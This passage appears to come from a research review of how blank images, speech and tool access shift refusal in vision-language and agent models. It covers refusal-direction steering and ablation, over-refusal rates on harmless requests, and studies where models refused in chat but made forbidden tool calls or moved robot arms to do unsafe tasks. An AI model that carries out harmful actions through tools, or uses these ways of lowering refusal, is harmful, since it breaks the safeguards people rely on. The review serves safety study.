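Here *f* is the hidden state at the last token, *d* points from harmful to harmless requests, and *f*(1) is the state with the image at full weight. The first term moves the state towards the harmful side, and the second keeps it close to where it started. On one set of attacks with blank images, this defence cut the attack success rate in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 47.3% to 7.3%, compared with 29.1% for ShiftDC. In a related model, an answer took an average of 4.0 seconds with this defence, 10.7 with ShiftDC and 3.7 with no defence. The main results don't include a text-only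 rate for those attacks, so we can't tell from the 47.3% whether the blank image caused any of the failures.

The two methods would behave differently if images made a model more likely to refuse, because ShiftDC removes a shift in either direction, while token reweighting only pushes towards refusal.

### A blank image can push either way

Zhang and colleagues tested whether images always weaken refusal. They sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky to 17 open-weight models, first as text alone and then with a plain white image. None of the requests mentions an image. Five of the models were tested with reasoning both on and off, making 22 settings in all.

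The blank image clearly changed the criterion *c*, the general readiness to refuse, in 17 of the 22 settings (the 95% interval excluded zero). Models became more ready to refuse in ten of these and less ready in seven. The table gives some of the largest changes. A positive shift means *c* fell and the model refused more.

| Setting | Harmful refused (%): text | With blank image | Harmless refused (%): text | With blank image | Shift |
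|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1 | 96.8 | 40.0 | 74.1 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 96.9 | 98.5 | 50.3 | 77.6 | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 97.5 | 93.4 | 50.8 | 27.8 | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Mixed | 87.2 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 71.9 | +0.48 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | 61.8 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 | −0.85 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 93.9 | 69.6 | 43.6 | 20.2 | −0.85 |

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the text-only rates of 90.1% and 40.0% have *z* values of 1.29 and −0.25. With the image, the rates of 96.8% and 74.1% have values of 1.85 and 0.65. The criterion and the shift are then

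$$c_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1.29 - 0.25}{2} = -0.52, \qquad c_{\text{blank}} = -\frac{1.85 + 0.65}{2} = -1.25$$

$$\Delta = -(c_{\text{blank}} - c_{\text{text}}) = 0.73$$

On the *z* scale, the refusal rate rose by 0.56 for harmful requests and 0.90 for harmless ones. The shift is the average of these two movements, and the loss of sensitivity is their difference, 0.34. In percentage points, the rate rose five times as much for harmless requests as for harmful ones, mostly because the same movement on the *z* scale changes a rate near 50% more than one near 100%.

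In 14 settings, the image clearly changed refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, and the two always rose or fell together. Sensitivity did not clearly change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. A second automated judge labelled the answers independently, agreed with the main judge on 95.3% of them, and found a clear shift in 18 settings.

Zhang and colleagues don't know why a given model becomes stricter or looser, but the table suggests that training matters more than architecture. The two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B moved in opposite directions, and so did the two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, both released with a safety training set called VLGuard. The shift that Zou and colleagues found in older models may therefore be one case of a more general effect whose direction depends on training.

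### Photographs and filler text

Replacing the white canvas with an everyday photograph gave nearly the same shift (correlation 0.97 across the 22 settings), as did rotating through twenty photographs (0.93). Image size also had little effect. In 11 of the 12 settings that could take a smaller image, the smallest one produced at least 77% of the shift from the standard size, often with about a quarter as many tokens.

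An image also makes the input longer, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with neutral filler text of the same token length. They have scored this control for 15 of the settings with a clear image shift. In nine of them, the filler moved the criterion far less than the image did, and in two it moved the criterion in the opposite direction. In the other four, including Gemma 3 12B, it moved the criterion about as far as the image or further, so length alone may explain the shift there. Results were similar when the filler came after the request, where most of the models receive the image.

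### Where the image takes effect

The researchers ran four tests to find out how an empty picture could affect the decision to refuse. The simplest looked at settings where the image came after the request. A token can draw only on tokens before it, so the image couldn't alter the hidden states at the request. The criterion still shifted clearly in 14 of these 19 settings, so the image must be able to act later, at the template tokens that follow the request or in the answer itself. Much of the evidence from text models also places the decision to refuse at the template tokens.

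To test that route, the researchers stopped all positions after the image from attending to the image tokens at every layer. The image tokens stayed in the input, so the other tokens kept their positions. The table shows refusal rates in percent. The Qwen and Kimi tests used only 100 harmless requests each.

| Model and requests | Text only | With image | With image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
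| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking moved the refusal rate back towards the text-only rate in every model, although the result for Kimi-VL could be due to chance. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking any third of the first 27 layers had some effect, but blocking the last nine had no clear effect. In MiMo-VL, refusals of harmless requests ended ten points above the text-only rate. The image could no longer affect the answer, so the excess must come from the blocking itself or from the later tokens being further along in the sequence. The LLaVA models receive the image before the request,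 so for them the test can't distinguish a change in how they process the request from a change in the final decision.

For the third test, Zhang and colleagues measured the projection on a refusal direction at the last input token, following the method of Zhao and colleagues. They fitted the relation between projection and refusal on text-only requests, then used it to predict how adding an image would change refusals of harmless requests. In three of the five models, the projection moved the same way as refusals. It accounted for 56% of the change in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% in LLaVA Clean, but in MiMo-VL it predicted a drop of 50.8 points when the actual drop was 23.7. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, refusals rose by 19.0 and 15.2 points, while the projection predicted almost no change. In those two models, either the image acts without moving the state along any refusal direction, or it moves the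 state along one that can't be found from text-only requests.

The last test, an intervention run only in Qwen3-VL-8B, supports drift most directly. The researchers took the average change that the image made to the hidden state at the last input token in layer 18 of 36. Across 100 harmless requests, adding this vector raised refusals by 21 points, and removing it lowered them by 17. The image itself raised refusals from 44 to 81, so one vector at one position reproduced about half of its effect. The vector was the same whatever the request asked, which fits a change in general readiness to refuse. The model already refused 97 of 100 harmful requests with or without the image, which left no room to test the effect on harmful requests.

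Zhang and colleagues adapted this intervention from Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), who had used it to restore refusals in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak images cut refusals from 100% to 15.9%. Subtracting the average shift caused by harmless images at layer 16 raised them to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector changed nothing. Subtracting the harmless-image shift worked better than subtracting a random vector in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer. Harmless and jailbreak images shifted the state in similar directions (cosines of at least 0.75), which is consistent with the photograph control.

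Yin and colleagues' audit kept only requests that the model had refused as text, so adding an image could only lower the refusal rate. This is why the audit seems to contradict the finding that images make many models stricter. Their scoring also exaggerated the drop. They looked for refusal phrases at the start of the answer and found refusal rates of 11 to 32% with images. When a language model judged the same conditions, the rates were 81 to 95%, and the average gain from the subtraction fell from 41 points to 8.

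The best correction in the audit varied by model family. A direction modelled on ShiftDC did best on Qwen2-VL-2B, subtracting the average image shift did best on Pixtral, and telling the model to ignore the image was enough on Qwen2.5-VL. A developer would also need to know whether images move a particular model toward or away from refusal, because subtracting the image's shift makes Qwen3-VL-8B refuse less.

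### Safe and unsafe pictures at the refusal end

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed a refusal direction from text and asked models to caption safe and unsafe images. In Gemma 3 4B, both kinds of image projected strongly towards refusal, yet the model declined to caption only 0.1% of the safe images and 18.2% of the unsafe ones. A strong projection evidently doesn't suggest refusal for an image as it would for a text request.

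The researchers' remedy was to centre the states. They averaged the hidden states for randomly coloured images, which contain nothing safe or unsafe, and subtracted that average from every image's state:

$$\hat h = h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}$$

Safe images then fell on the same side as text requests the model answered, and unsafe images on the same side as those it refused. The difference between safe and unsafe images in average cosine with the refusal direction also rose from close to zero in all three models examined.

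Centring did not add any information about harm. Subtracting the same vector from every state leaves the distance between safe and unsafe images along the refusal direction exactly as it was:

$$(h_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu)\cdot \hat r - (h_{\text{safe}} - \mu)\cdot \hat r = (h_{\text{unsafe}} - h_{\text{safe}})\cdot \hat r$$

Suppose that unsafe images have an average projection of 10, safe ones 8 and coloured ones 9, and that each state has a length of about 100. The cosines for unsafe and safe images are then almost the same, at 0.10 and 0.08. Centring subtracts 9 from each projection, which leaves 1 and −1. If the centred states have a length of about 10, the cosines become 0.1 and −0.1. Before centring, a large component common to all the images hid this difference and put the zero point in the wrong place. This resembles a change in the criterion more than a loss of sensitivity.

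D'Incà and colleagues' safety method steers a model towards refusal only when the centred projection is positive, so its results depend on where zero is set. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the method raised refusals of unsafe images from 14.2% to 78.5% and refusals of safe images from 0.1% to 2.2%. Molmo2 refused 7.3% of safe images with centring and 99.2% without it. Centring made less difference for Gemma, which refused 1.3% of safe images with it and 4.0% without it, although Gemma's projections had looked the most misplaced. The method also made some models less accurate, with Qwen3.5 falling from 50.8% to 38.2% on a test of visual reasoning and knowledge.

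Centring suggests that part of what Zou and colleagues saw was also an offset common to all images, since their text-trained classifier labelled most inputs as safe whatever they contained. But the offset can't have been the whole problem, because their retrained classifier could adjust for it and still reached only 65%. This kind of loss probably comes from moving part of the harmful content into the picture, since a blank image left LLaVA Clean's sensitivity unchanged.

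The direction of the offset also differs, towards harmless in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and towards refusal in Gemma. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies used different models, tasks and reference points. But the difference makes a projection measured with images hard to interpret until someone has calibrated it on images or intervened on it.

### Does the text still decide?

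Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* and concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request, not on the image. They combined 472 harmful requests, unrelated harmless questions and a neutral instruction with eight image conditions, including no image and a blank image. The blank image changed the refusal rate for harmful requests by less than four percentage points in seven of the ten models.

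The two groups' measurements agree well, although Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 97.0% to 98.5% in Li and colleagues' data and from 96.9% to 98.5% in Zhang and colleagues' data. The large effect, a 27-point rise in refusals, was on harmless requests that sound risky, which Li and colleagues didn't include. Their harmless questions were so ordinary that models refused only 1 to 6% of them without an image. They had also chosen harmful requests that models consistently refuse as text, and they note that their conclusions apply only to such cases. A moderate change in the criterion hardly affects refusal rates for requests this far from the borderline.

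The text still matters more. In all 22 of Zhang and colleagues' settings, switching from harmless to harmful requests changes the text-only refusal rate more than adding a blank image changes the rate for either kind of request. These results support "primarily the text" but contradict "not the image". Li and colleagues' own results also include exceptions. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a blank image raised refusals of harmful requests from 85.6% to 95.6%, and harmful pictures raised refusals of harmless questions from 6.1% to 41.6%.

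Their case also rests on a search inside the models for individual neurons, single numbers within a layer, that contribute to refusal. Searching with text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons in each model. Setting these to their average values for safe requests lowered refusals of harmful requests by 43 points on average. The same search with harmful images found at most nine neurons in any model, and setting those to their averages had no consistent effect on new tests. When the harm was only in the picture, setting the text neurons to their averages still lowered refusals by about 20 points.

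This is good evidence that images and text share much of the mechanism for refusing. But it is little evidence about whether an image can change whether the model refuses, because an image could shift the criterion for refusing by acting on those same neurons. The attention experiments also suggest a shared mechanism, with the final positions of the input using information from both the request and the image.

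### Little comparable evidence for audio

Speech allows a similar test, since the same request can be typed or spoken. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied five models that accept spoken requests. They measured the difference in log-odds between first words that open a refusal and first words that open an answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating a direction at layer 16 that separates harmful from harmless requests lowered this difference by 7.10. Ablating the corresponding direction where the audio enters the language model lowered it by only 0.013.

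A direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect on spoken requests that a direction computed from speech had, so refusal of speech seems to rely on a direction the model already uses for text. The size of the effect is less certain because the harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones did not. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the drop in the margin shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. Lowering the margin also didn't always change the answer. Ablation turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

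In *SARSteer*, by contrast, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that steering two audio models with directions taken from speech made attacks more successful, so they derived their refusal vector from text instead. One of the failed vectors ran from harmful to safe speech. Results from Arditi and colleagues in text models suggest that adding such a vector should lower refusal, so its failure isn't evidence of a problem specific to audio. The other ran from harmful requests the model answered to ones it refused, and its failure is stronger evidence of such a problem. Lin and colleagues explain both failures with plots in which harmful and safe speech in Qwen2-Audio are already separate in the early layers, whereas typed requests separate only in the middle layers. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

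*AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that steering three open audio models can reduce over-refusal, but may also reduce refusals of harmful requests. There is evidence that speech and text share a refusal direction, but none of these studies measures how far the projection onto it moves when a request is spoken instead of typed, or how a silent or irrelevant recording affects refusal.

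## Why do models refuse less when they have tools?

A model with tools can take actions as well as write text. For each tool, the developer adds a schema to the context that gives the tool's name and the arguments it takes. The model can then write a structured call, for example to send an email, and the surrounding software carries it out. To refuse a request, the model therefore has to leave out the call as well as decline in words.

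*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar et al.) gave early evidence that models can refuse harmful instructions as chatbots but carry them out when they control a web browser. After people rewrote the instructions, agents built on GPT-4o and o1-preview attempted 98 and 63 of 100 harmful tasks, so these figures reflect both the browser and the rewriting. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang et al., 2025) linked the weakness to three features of browser agents. Their software puts the user's request in the system prompt, the model acts in many steps, and it processes a growing record of pages and actions.

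### Refusing after the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six large models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked them for data or actions that each field's rules forbid. A program checked every tool call against those rules. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of interactions, compared with 21 to 33% for the other five models.

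Most of Claude's lead came from using tools less. It made no calls in 74% of interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. In interactions with at least one call, every model, including Claude, avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time.

The models also sometimes refused in words and made a forbidden call in the same interaction. Even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 interactions, about 5% of those with that prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases.

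Cartagena and Teixeira scored the first message after the last tool call, so the refusals they counted came after the calls, although they describe the two as simultaneous. A model may have fetched a confidential record and then declined to show it, which keeps the record from the user. But a refusal can't undo a call that has already sent a document elsewhere. The benchmark also has no condition without tools, so it can't show how often these models would have refused in plain chat.

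### Which part of the tool setting lowers refusal?

Rodríguez and colleagues made that comparison with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that each come with the tools needed to carry them out. They gave eight open-weight models the same requests in five conditions. In the first, plain chat, they asked for an answer in prose. In the second, "agent wording", they added a system prompt that described an autonomous assistant working in a live environment, but supplied no tools. In the third and fourth, they supplied the tools but still asked for prose, and in one of these two they also added a line to the system prompt urging the model to make tool calls. In the fifth, they told the model to carry out the request with the tools. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

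| Model | Chat | Agent wording | Tools visible | Tools visible, calls urged | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
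| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points when models moved from chat to tool use. Agent wording alone did little to reduce refusal, and it clearly raised refusal in two models. Visible tools accounted for 35 to 88% of the full drop when the system prompt urged models to call them, and for 23 to 62% when it didn't.

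For those shares, Rodríguez and colleagues counted a model with tools as complying only if it called one of the tools that the harmful task required. In the two conditions that asked for prose, a model therefore had to make a call that the user's message hadn't asked for. A harmful answer in prose didn't count, so these conditions may understate the drop in refusals. They mostly measure how readily a model acts once it has a tool.

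In chat, the models also refused 23 to 61% of AgentHarm's harmless requests by the same criteria, sometimes partly because they had no tools to carry them out. Qwen3-8B refused 97.1% of harmful requests and 38.6% of harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity *d'* of 2.2 and a criterion *c* of −0.8, a strong bias towards refusing. Some of the drop in refusals with tools could therefore be because the models became less reluctant in general. We can't separate changes in sensitivity from changes in criterion without matching refusal rates for harmless requests with tools.

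Two checks suggest that the gap isn't specific to this setup. On the full set of tasks, models refused about as often when they could act over many turns as when they gave a single reply (an average difference of 6.3 points), except for Llama 3.1 8B, where refusal rose from 7.5% to 31.6%. Rodríguez and colleagues also created 250 requests to send someone's private information to a third person, and tested them in chat and with tools under the same system prompt. With tools, refusal fell from 99.6% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 86.4% to 0% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 56.4% to 48.4% in Gemma 4 12B. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 34.0% to 29.6%, which could be due to chance.

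How much the refusal rate drops depends heavily on the requests. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares 1,040 matched pairs of prompts and reports that gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 45.0%, about twice its drop on AgentHarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell less, from 80.7% to 69.9%.

The content a tool returns can affect refusal more than the use of the tool itself. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) measures the probability that Qwen2.5-7B starts its answer with a refusal. A web page on the topic of the harmful request lowered this probability from 0.83 to 0.18. An unrelated page of the same length, fetched with the same tool and wrapped in the same markers, lowered it only to 0.77. In a 14-billion-parameter version, the probability fell from 0.92 to 0.30 with the related page and to 0.79 with the unrelated one. The test used requests that had already shown the effect,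 so the typical drop is probably smaller, but comparing the two pages still separates the effect of content from that of format.

### A weaker signal or a higher bar?

Tools could lower refusal by weakening the model's harm signal or by making the model demand a stronger one. A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose that a model refuses when the push from the harm signal exceeds the pull of the alternative, which is an answer in chat and a call with tools:

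$$k\,p > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > p^{*} = \frac{a}{k}$$

Here *p* is the harm projection, *k* is how strongly it promotes refusal, and *a* is the pull of the alternative. If *k* is 1 and *a* is 2, the model refuses a request with a projection of 3. Tools could make it comply by lowering the projection to 1 (drift) or by raising *a* to 4, which would raise the harm threshold *p\** to 4.

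Rodríguez and colleagues favour the higher-threshold explanation, partly because harm remains readable when models have tools. The harm direction fitted in chat ranks requests correctly 81 to 95% of the time in chat and 76 to 91% with tools. That drop is too small to explain by itself why Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 94% to 10%. In the privacy test, a readout perfectly separated the private messages from the harmless ones in Qwen3-8B, even though the model refused none of the private ones with tools. This may have been easy, though, because the harmless requests stated that the message should contain nothing private.

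A signal can stay readable and still shift towards the harmless side. In the dense models (those that use all their weights for every token, which excludes gpt-oss-20b), the projection was lower with tools for 81 to 100% of requests. To find out whether this shift was specific to harm, Rodríguez and colleagues compared it with shifts along 400 random directions. For a direction *u*, they computed

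$$d(u) = \frac{|\Delta \cdot u|}{s(u)}$$

where Δ is the average change in the hidden state between chat and tools, and *s*(*u*) is the standard deviation of the projections within each setting. The shift along the harm direction was 0.70 to 1.36 standard deviations. It fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles of the random shifts, so tools moved the state no further along the harm direction than along an arbitrary one.

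This control rules out a shift specific to the harm direction, but drift could still be a cause of the lost refusals. Refusal may depend on the model's harm projection and not on most random directions. If so, a shift along the harm direction would affect refusals even if it were no larger than the shifts along random directions.

By a rough calculation, drift could be large enough to cause the whole drop in refusal in Ministral but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In Ministral, the shift was 1.36 standard deviations and refusal fell by 0.71 on the *z* scale. In Llama, the shift was 0.70 standard deviations and refusal fell by 2.87. The two units are only roughly comparable, because the standard deviation covers harmful and harmless requests together.

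Comparing requests with the same projection is a better test. Rodríguez and colleagues found that refusal depended on the projection differently with and without tools, so drift can't be the whole cause. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm projections, refusal was 43 to 98 points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller among the third with the highest projections. With tools, refusal rose almost like a step as the projection increased, whereas in chat it was high at nearly all projections.

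This evidence supports a higher refusal threshold with tools, but it doesn't establish precisely how much higher. In five models, every harmful request lies above the chat threshold, so that threshold is extrapolated. The harm direction also differs between chat and tool use, so equal projections onto one direction may not mean equally strong harm signals. Because the harm and refusal directions are nearly the same at the decision position, part of the harm projection may already reflect a decision to refuse.

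The two settings also seem to produce the harm signal through partly different neurons. Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each neuron in four late layers contributed to the harm projection. These contributions were almost identical between two halves of the data from the same setting (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 in the dense models), but correlated at only 0.11 to 0.45 between chat and tools. In every dense model, switching off the neurons that mattered most for one setting lowered that setting's projection more than switching off those that mattered most for the other. A similar test on attention heads gave no consistent result. The researchers didn't measure the effect on refusal, so different neurons don't necessarily mean that the models refuse in different ways.

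### A drop in the projection

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on a weaker signal as the explanation. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. They present each harmful or harmless purpose as plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure to comply. Twenty automatic rules flag unsafe tool calls. The five open-weight models refused 44 to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, they made unsafe calls on 10 to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, mainly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

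The paper computes a direction from harmful and harmless chat requests at the decision position and calls it a refusal direction. With tools, the average projection of harmful requests onto this direction fell significantly in four of the five models and hardly changed in Llama 3.1 70B. Within each model, a lower projection predicted an unsafe call (AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86).

Llama is the only model that both studies tested, and both found that its harm direction rotates between chat and tool settings. The cosine between the chat and tool directions was 0.21 for Gupta and colleagues and 0.26 for Rodríguez and colleagues. A stable projection on the chat direction is therefore weak evidence that Llama's harm signal stayed equally strong with tools.

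For other models, the cosines differ more between the studies. Gupta and colleagues report 0.74 to 0.80 for Qwen3-14B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 27B, and conclude that tools weaken the signal in these models without replacing it. Rodríguez and colleagues report 0.22 and 0.25 for the two Gemma 4 models on AgentHarm, but 0.67 and 0.65 on the privacy requests. So the measured rotation depends on the requests, and probably also on the layer, because the two directions moved apart in later layers in most models.

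The random-direction control matters most for interpreting the drop in the projection. Gupta and colleagues tested random directions only by ablating them, which left refusal in chat almost unchanged. They didn't measure how far tools moved the state along those directions. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools move the state a lot in general, so a significant drop may not be specific to the refusal direction.

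There is also reason to doubt that the direction represents refusal. In Command R, ablating it lowered refusal in chat from 68% to 33%, as expected of a refusal direction. But in Qwen, ablation raised refusal from 78% to 94%, and in Gemma, ablating a corrected version of the direction raised it from 66% to 100%. All five chosen layers lie in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search. Only Command R's direction also passed their check that ablation should barely change answers to harmless requests.

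### Restoring the signal

If a weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues tested this on harmful requests with tools by replacing the projection at one layer with its value for the matching chat request. The table shows how many of the unsafe calls disappeared, and whether the model made a safe call instead or no call. Figures are percentages, and some parts don't add up to their total because of rounding.

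| Model | Prompts with unsafe calls before | Unsafe calls prevented | By a safe call | By no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| Command R 7B | 12 | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 90 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 13 | 3 | 9 |

Most of the remaining calls were still unsafe (80 to 96%). Gemma's 90% stands out, but it is based on about 40 unsafe calls and consists almost entirely of calls the model stopped making.

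The edit prevented 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, even though Llama's average projection had barely dropped and there was little to restore. Compared with this rough baseline, the 20% for Mistral and 24% for Qwen are less impressive. A random edit of the same size would have been a better baseline. Llama's unsafe rate was also 61% in this test and 29% in the main one, so the samples may not be comparable.

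In Qwen and Llama, the drop in tool calls may only reflect disruption to the model. Steering Qwen along the direction lowered the share of harmful prompts on which it called any tool, but so did ablating the direction (from 59% to 37%). Llama showed the same pattern. If the direction controlled refusal of tool requests, the two interventions should have had opposite effects. They did in Command R, which called tools on 13.5% of harmful prompts before ablation and 23% after. Command R therefore provides the best evidence that a weaker refusal signal contributes to unsafe calls, although steering prevented only a third of them.

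Steering also shows the drawbacks of using the direction as a safeguard. The table gives percentages for each model without steering and at the highest tested strength that still produced mostly coherent text.

| Model | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Tool use on harmless requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54 → 24 | 66 → 48 | 0 → 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 → 1 | 51 → 5 | 3 → 8 |
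| Command R 7B | 12 → 4 | 42 → 40 | 3 → 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 → 4 | 39 → 7 | 22 → 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 → 2 | 93 → 12 | 3 → 41 |

In Mistral and Llama, the unsafe calls nearly disappeared because the models almost stopped using tools. Weaker steering worked better in Mistral, reducing unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. Nothing Gupta and colleagues tried removed nearly all unsafe calls while leaving the model useful. Most of these results are more consistent with the direction affecting how readily a model acts than with it helping the model choose safe actions.

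The prompts also changed when tools were added, which complicates both accounts. Gupta and colleagues mentioned specific tools in the prompts that came with tools but not in the chat prompts, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the wording. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the request the same but changed the instruction after it. They also found that the same automated attack overcame refusals more easily with tools than in chat, which either account could explain.

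### A tendency to act

Neither account explains where a higher threshold would come from. A tool setting may strengthen the pull of the alternative (*a* in the simple model) before the language model has evaluated any harm. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied that pull in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, using harmless requests, mostly programming tasks.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which starts every tool call with a particular token, so the first token of a reply shows whether the model will call a tool or answer in text. They removed parts of the surrounding prompt and measured the probability of a call, both for neutrally worded tasks and for "analysis" requests, which asked the model to discuss the task instead of doing it. The parts were the role text, which described the assistant, the schema, which described the tool, and the format template, which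 showed how to write a call. The table gives the average probability of a call in percent.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role text, schema and format template | 84.9 | 0.4 |
| Role text and schema | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Role text and format template | 95.2 | 41.1 |
| Format template only | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The format template made the model tend to call a tool, and the schema made that tendency depend on what the user wanted. Without the template, role text and a schema produced almost no calls. This fits the finding that agent wording alone hardly lowers refusal. Software often inserts the format template along with the schemas, so making tools "visible" to a model may also add the text that leads it to call them.

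The request still affected whether the model called a tool. With the full prompt, the model made no calls in reply to empty messages or unrelated questions, and asking it to discuss a task instead of doing it stopped nearly all calls. Gong and colleagues found that asking for discussion activates features in the middle-to-late layers that reduce the model's tendency to call a tool, while requests to act mostly leave that tendency in place. Switching off the five most influential of these features raised the call rate on analysis requests from zero to 25.5%.

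To test the tendency causally, they computed a tool-call vector from pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss". The vector is the average difference between the paired prompts' hidden states at the decision position in layer 24. Adding it made the model call a tool on every new analysis request, and subtracting it stopped the calls on requests to act. In long conversations from a customer service test, subtracting the vector prevented 36.7% of calls, and adding it caused calls in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions. Similar vectors worked in six other models, though less well in Granite 3.3 8B.

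Gong and colleagues compare this mechanism with refusal, since in both a compact signal overrides a strong default. If the two signals compete at the decision position, a harm signal strong enough to stop an answer in chat may be too weak to stop a tool call, even if the model represents harm in the same way. Something similar may happen in multiple choice, where the instruction to reply with a letter makes refusal compete with the answer letters.

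That link remains a hypothesis, because none of the requests were harmful. Subtracting the tool-call vector when the model processes harmful requests with tools would test it. If refusals returned, a strong tendency to act would explain much of the drop in refusals. If the model instead wrote a harmful answer in prose, the vector would control only whether the model complies through a tool call or in text. Neither result would show when the tendency arises in training, which is covered in "Why does training leave refusal tied to format?".

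### When the tool is a robot

Proprietary models show a similar gap in their behaviour. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five unsafe instructions for a two-armed robot, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. In a simulation, the models refused 73% of requests for written instructions. They refused 84% when the prompt said they controlled a robot but asked only for a plan, so the robot wording didn't lower refusal. When the models wrote control code or moved the arms themselves, refusal fell to between 18 and 25%. On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they controlled the position of its grippers.

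The text requests name the objects, whereas a robot controller has to recognise them from camera images, so Sun and colleagues gave the controllers the same list of objects. On the three tasks that involved the burner, a toaster and a battery pack, the models refused 82% of the requests for a plan, but none of the trials in which they had the list and controlled the robot. Missing information can't explain that difference. But the controllers also had images and many steps to handle, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of being able to act.

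The transcripts don't establish a single cause. In 174 real runs where a model put the can on the burner, it never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, although the same models cite these dangers when asked in text. This looks more like a missing harm signal than a high threshold for refusal, at least when the model has to infer the danger. AgentHarm's requests usually state the harm openly, which may be why harm stays readable there. A model may also represent a danger without mentioning it in the transcript.

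When told in text to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll, GPT-5.6 Sol refused every time. When given the same list of objects and control of the robot, it identified the doll as the target and attempted the stab in every trial. Stabbing a doll harms nobody, but recognizing the target evidently no longer led the model to refuse.

### Safety prompts with tools

A developer can also tell the model to be careful with its tools. Cartagena and Teixeira compared a neutral system prompt, one with an instruction to check that each call was authorised, and one with encouragement to use tools freely. The table shows the percentage of interactions without a forbidden call.

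| Model | Neutral | Safety prompt | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
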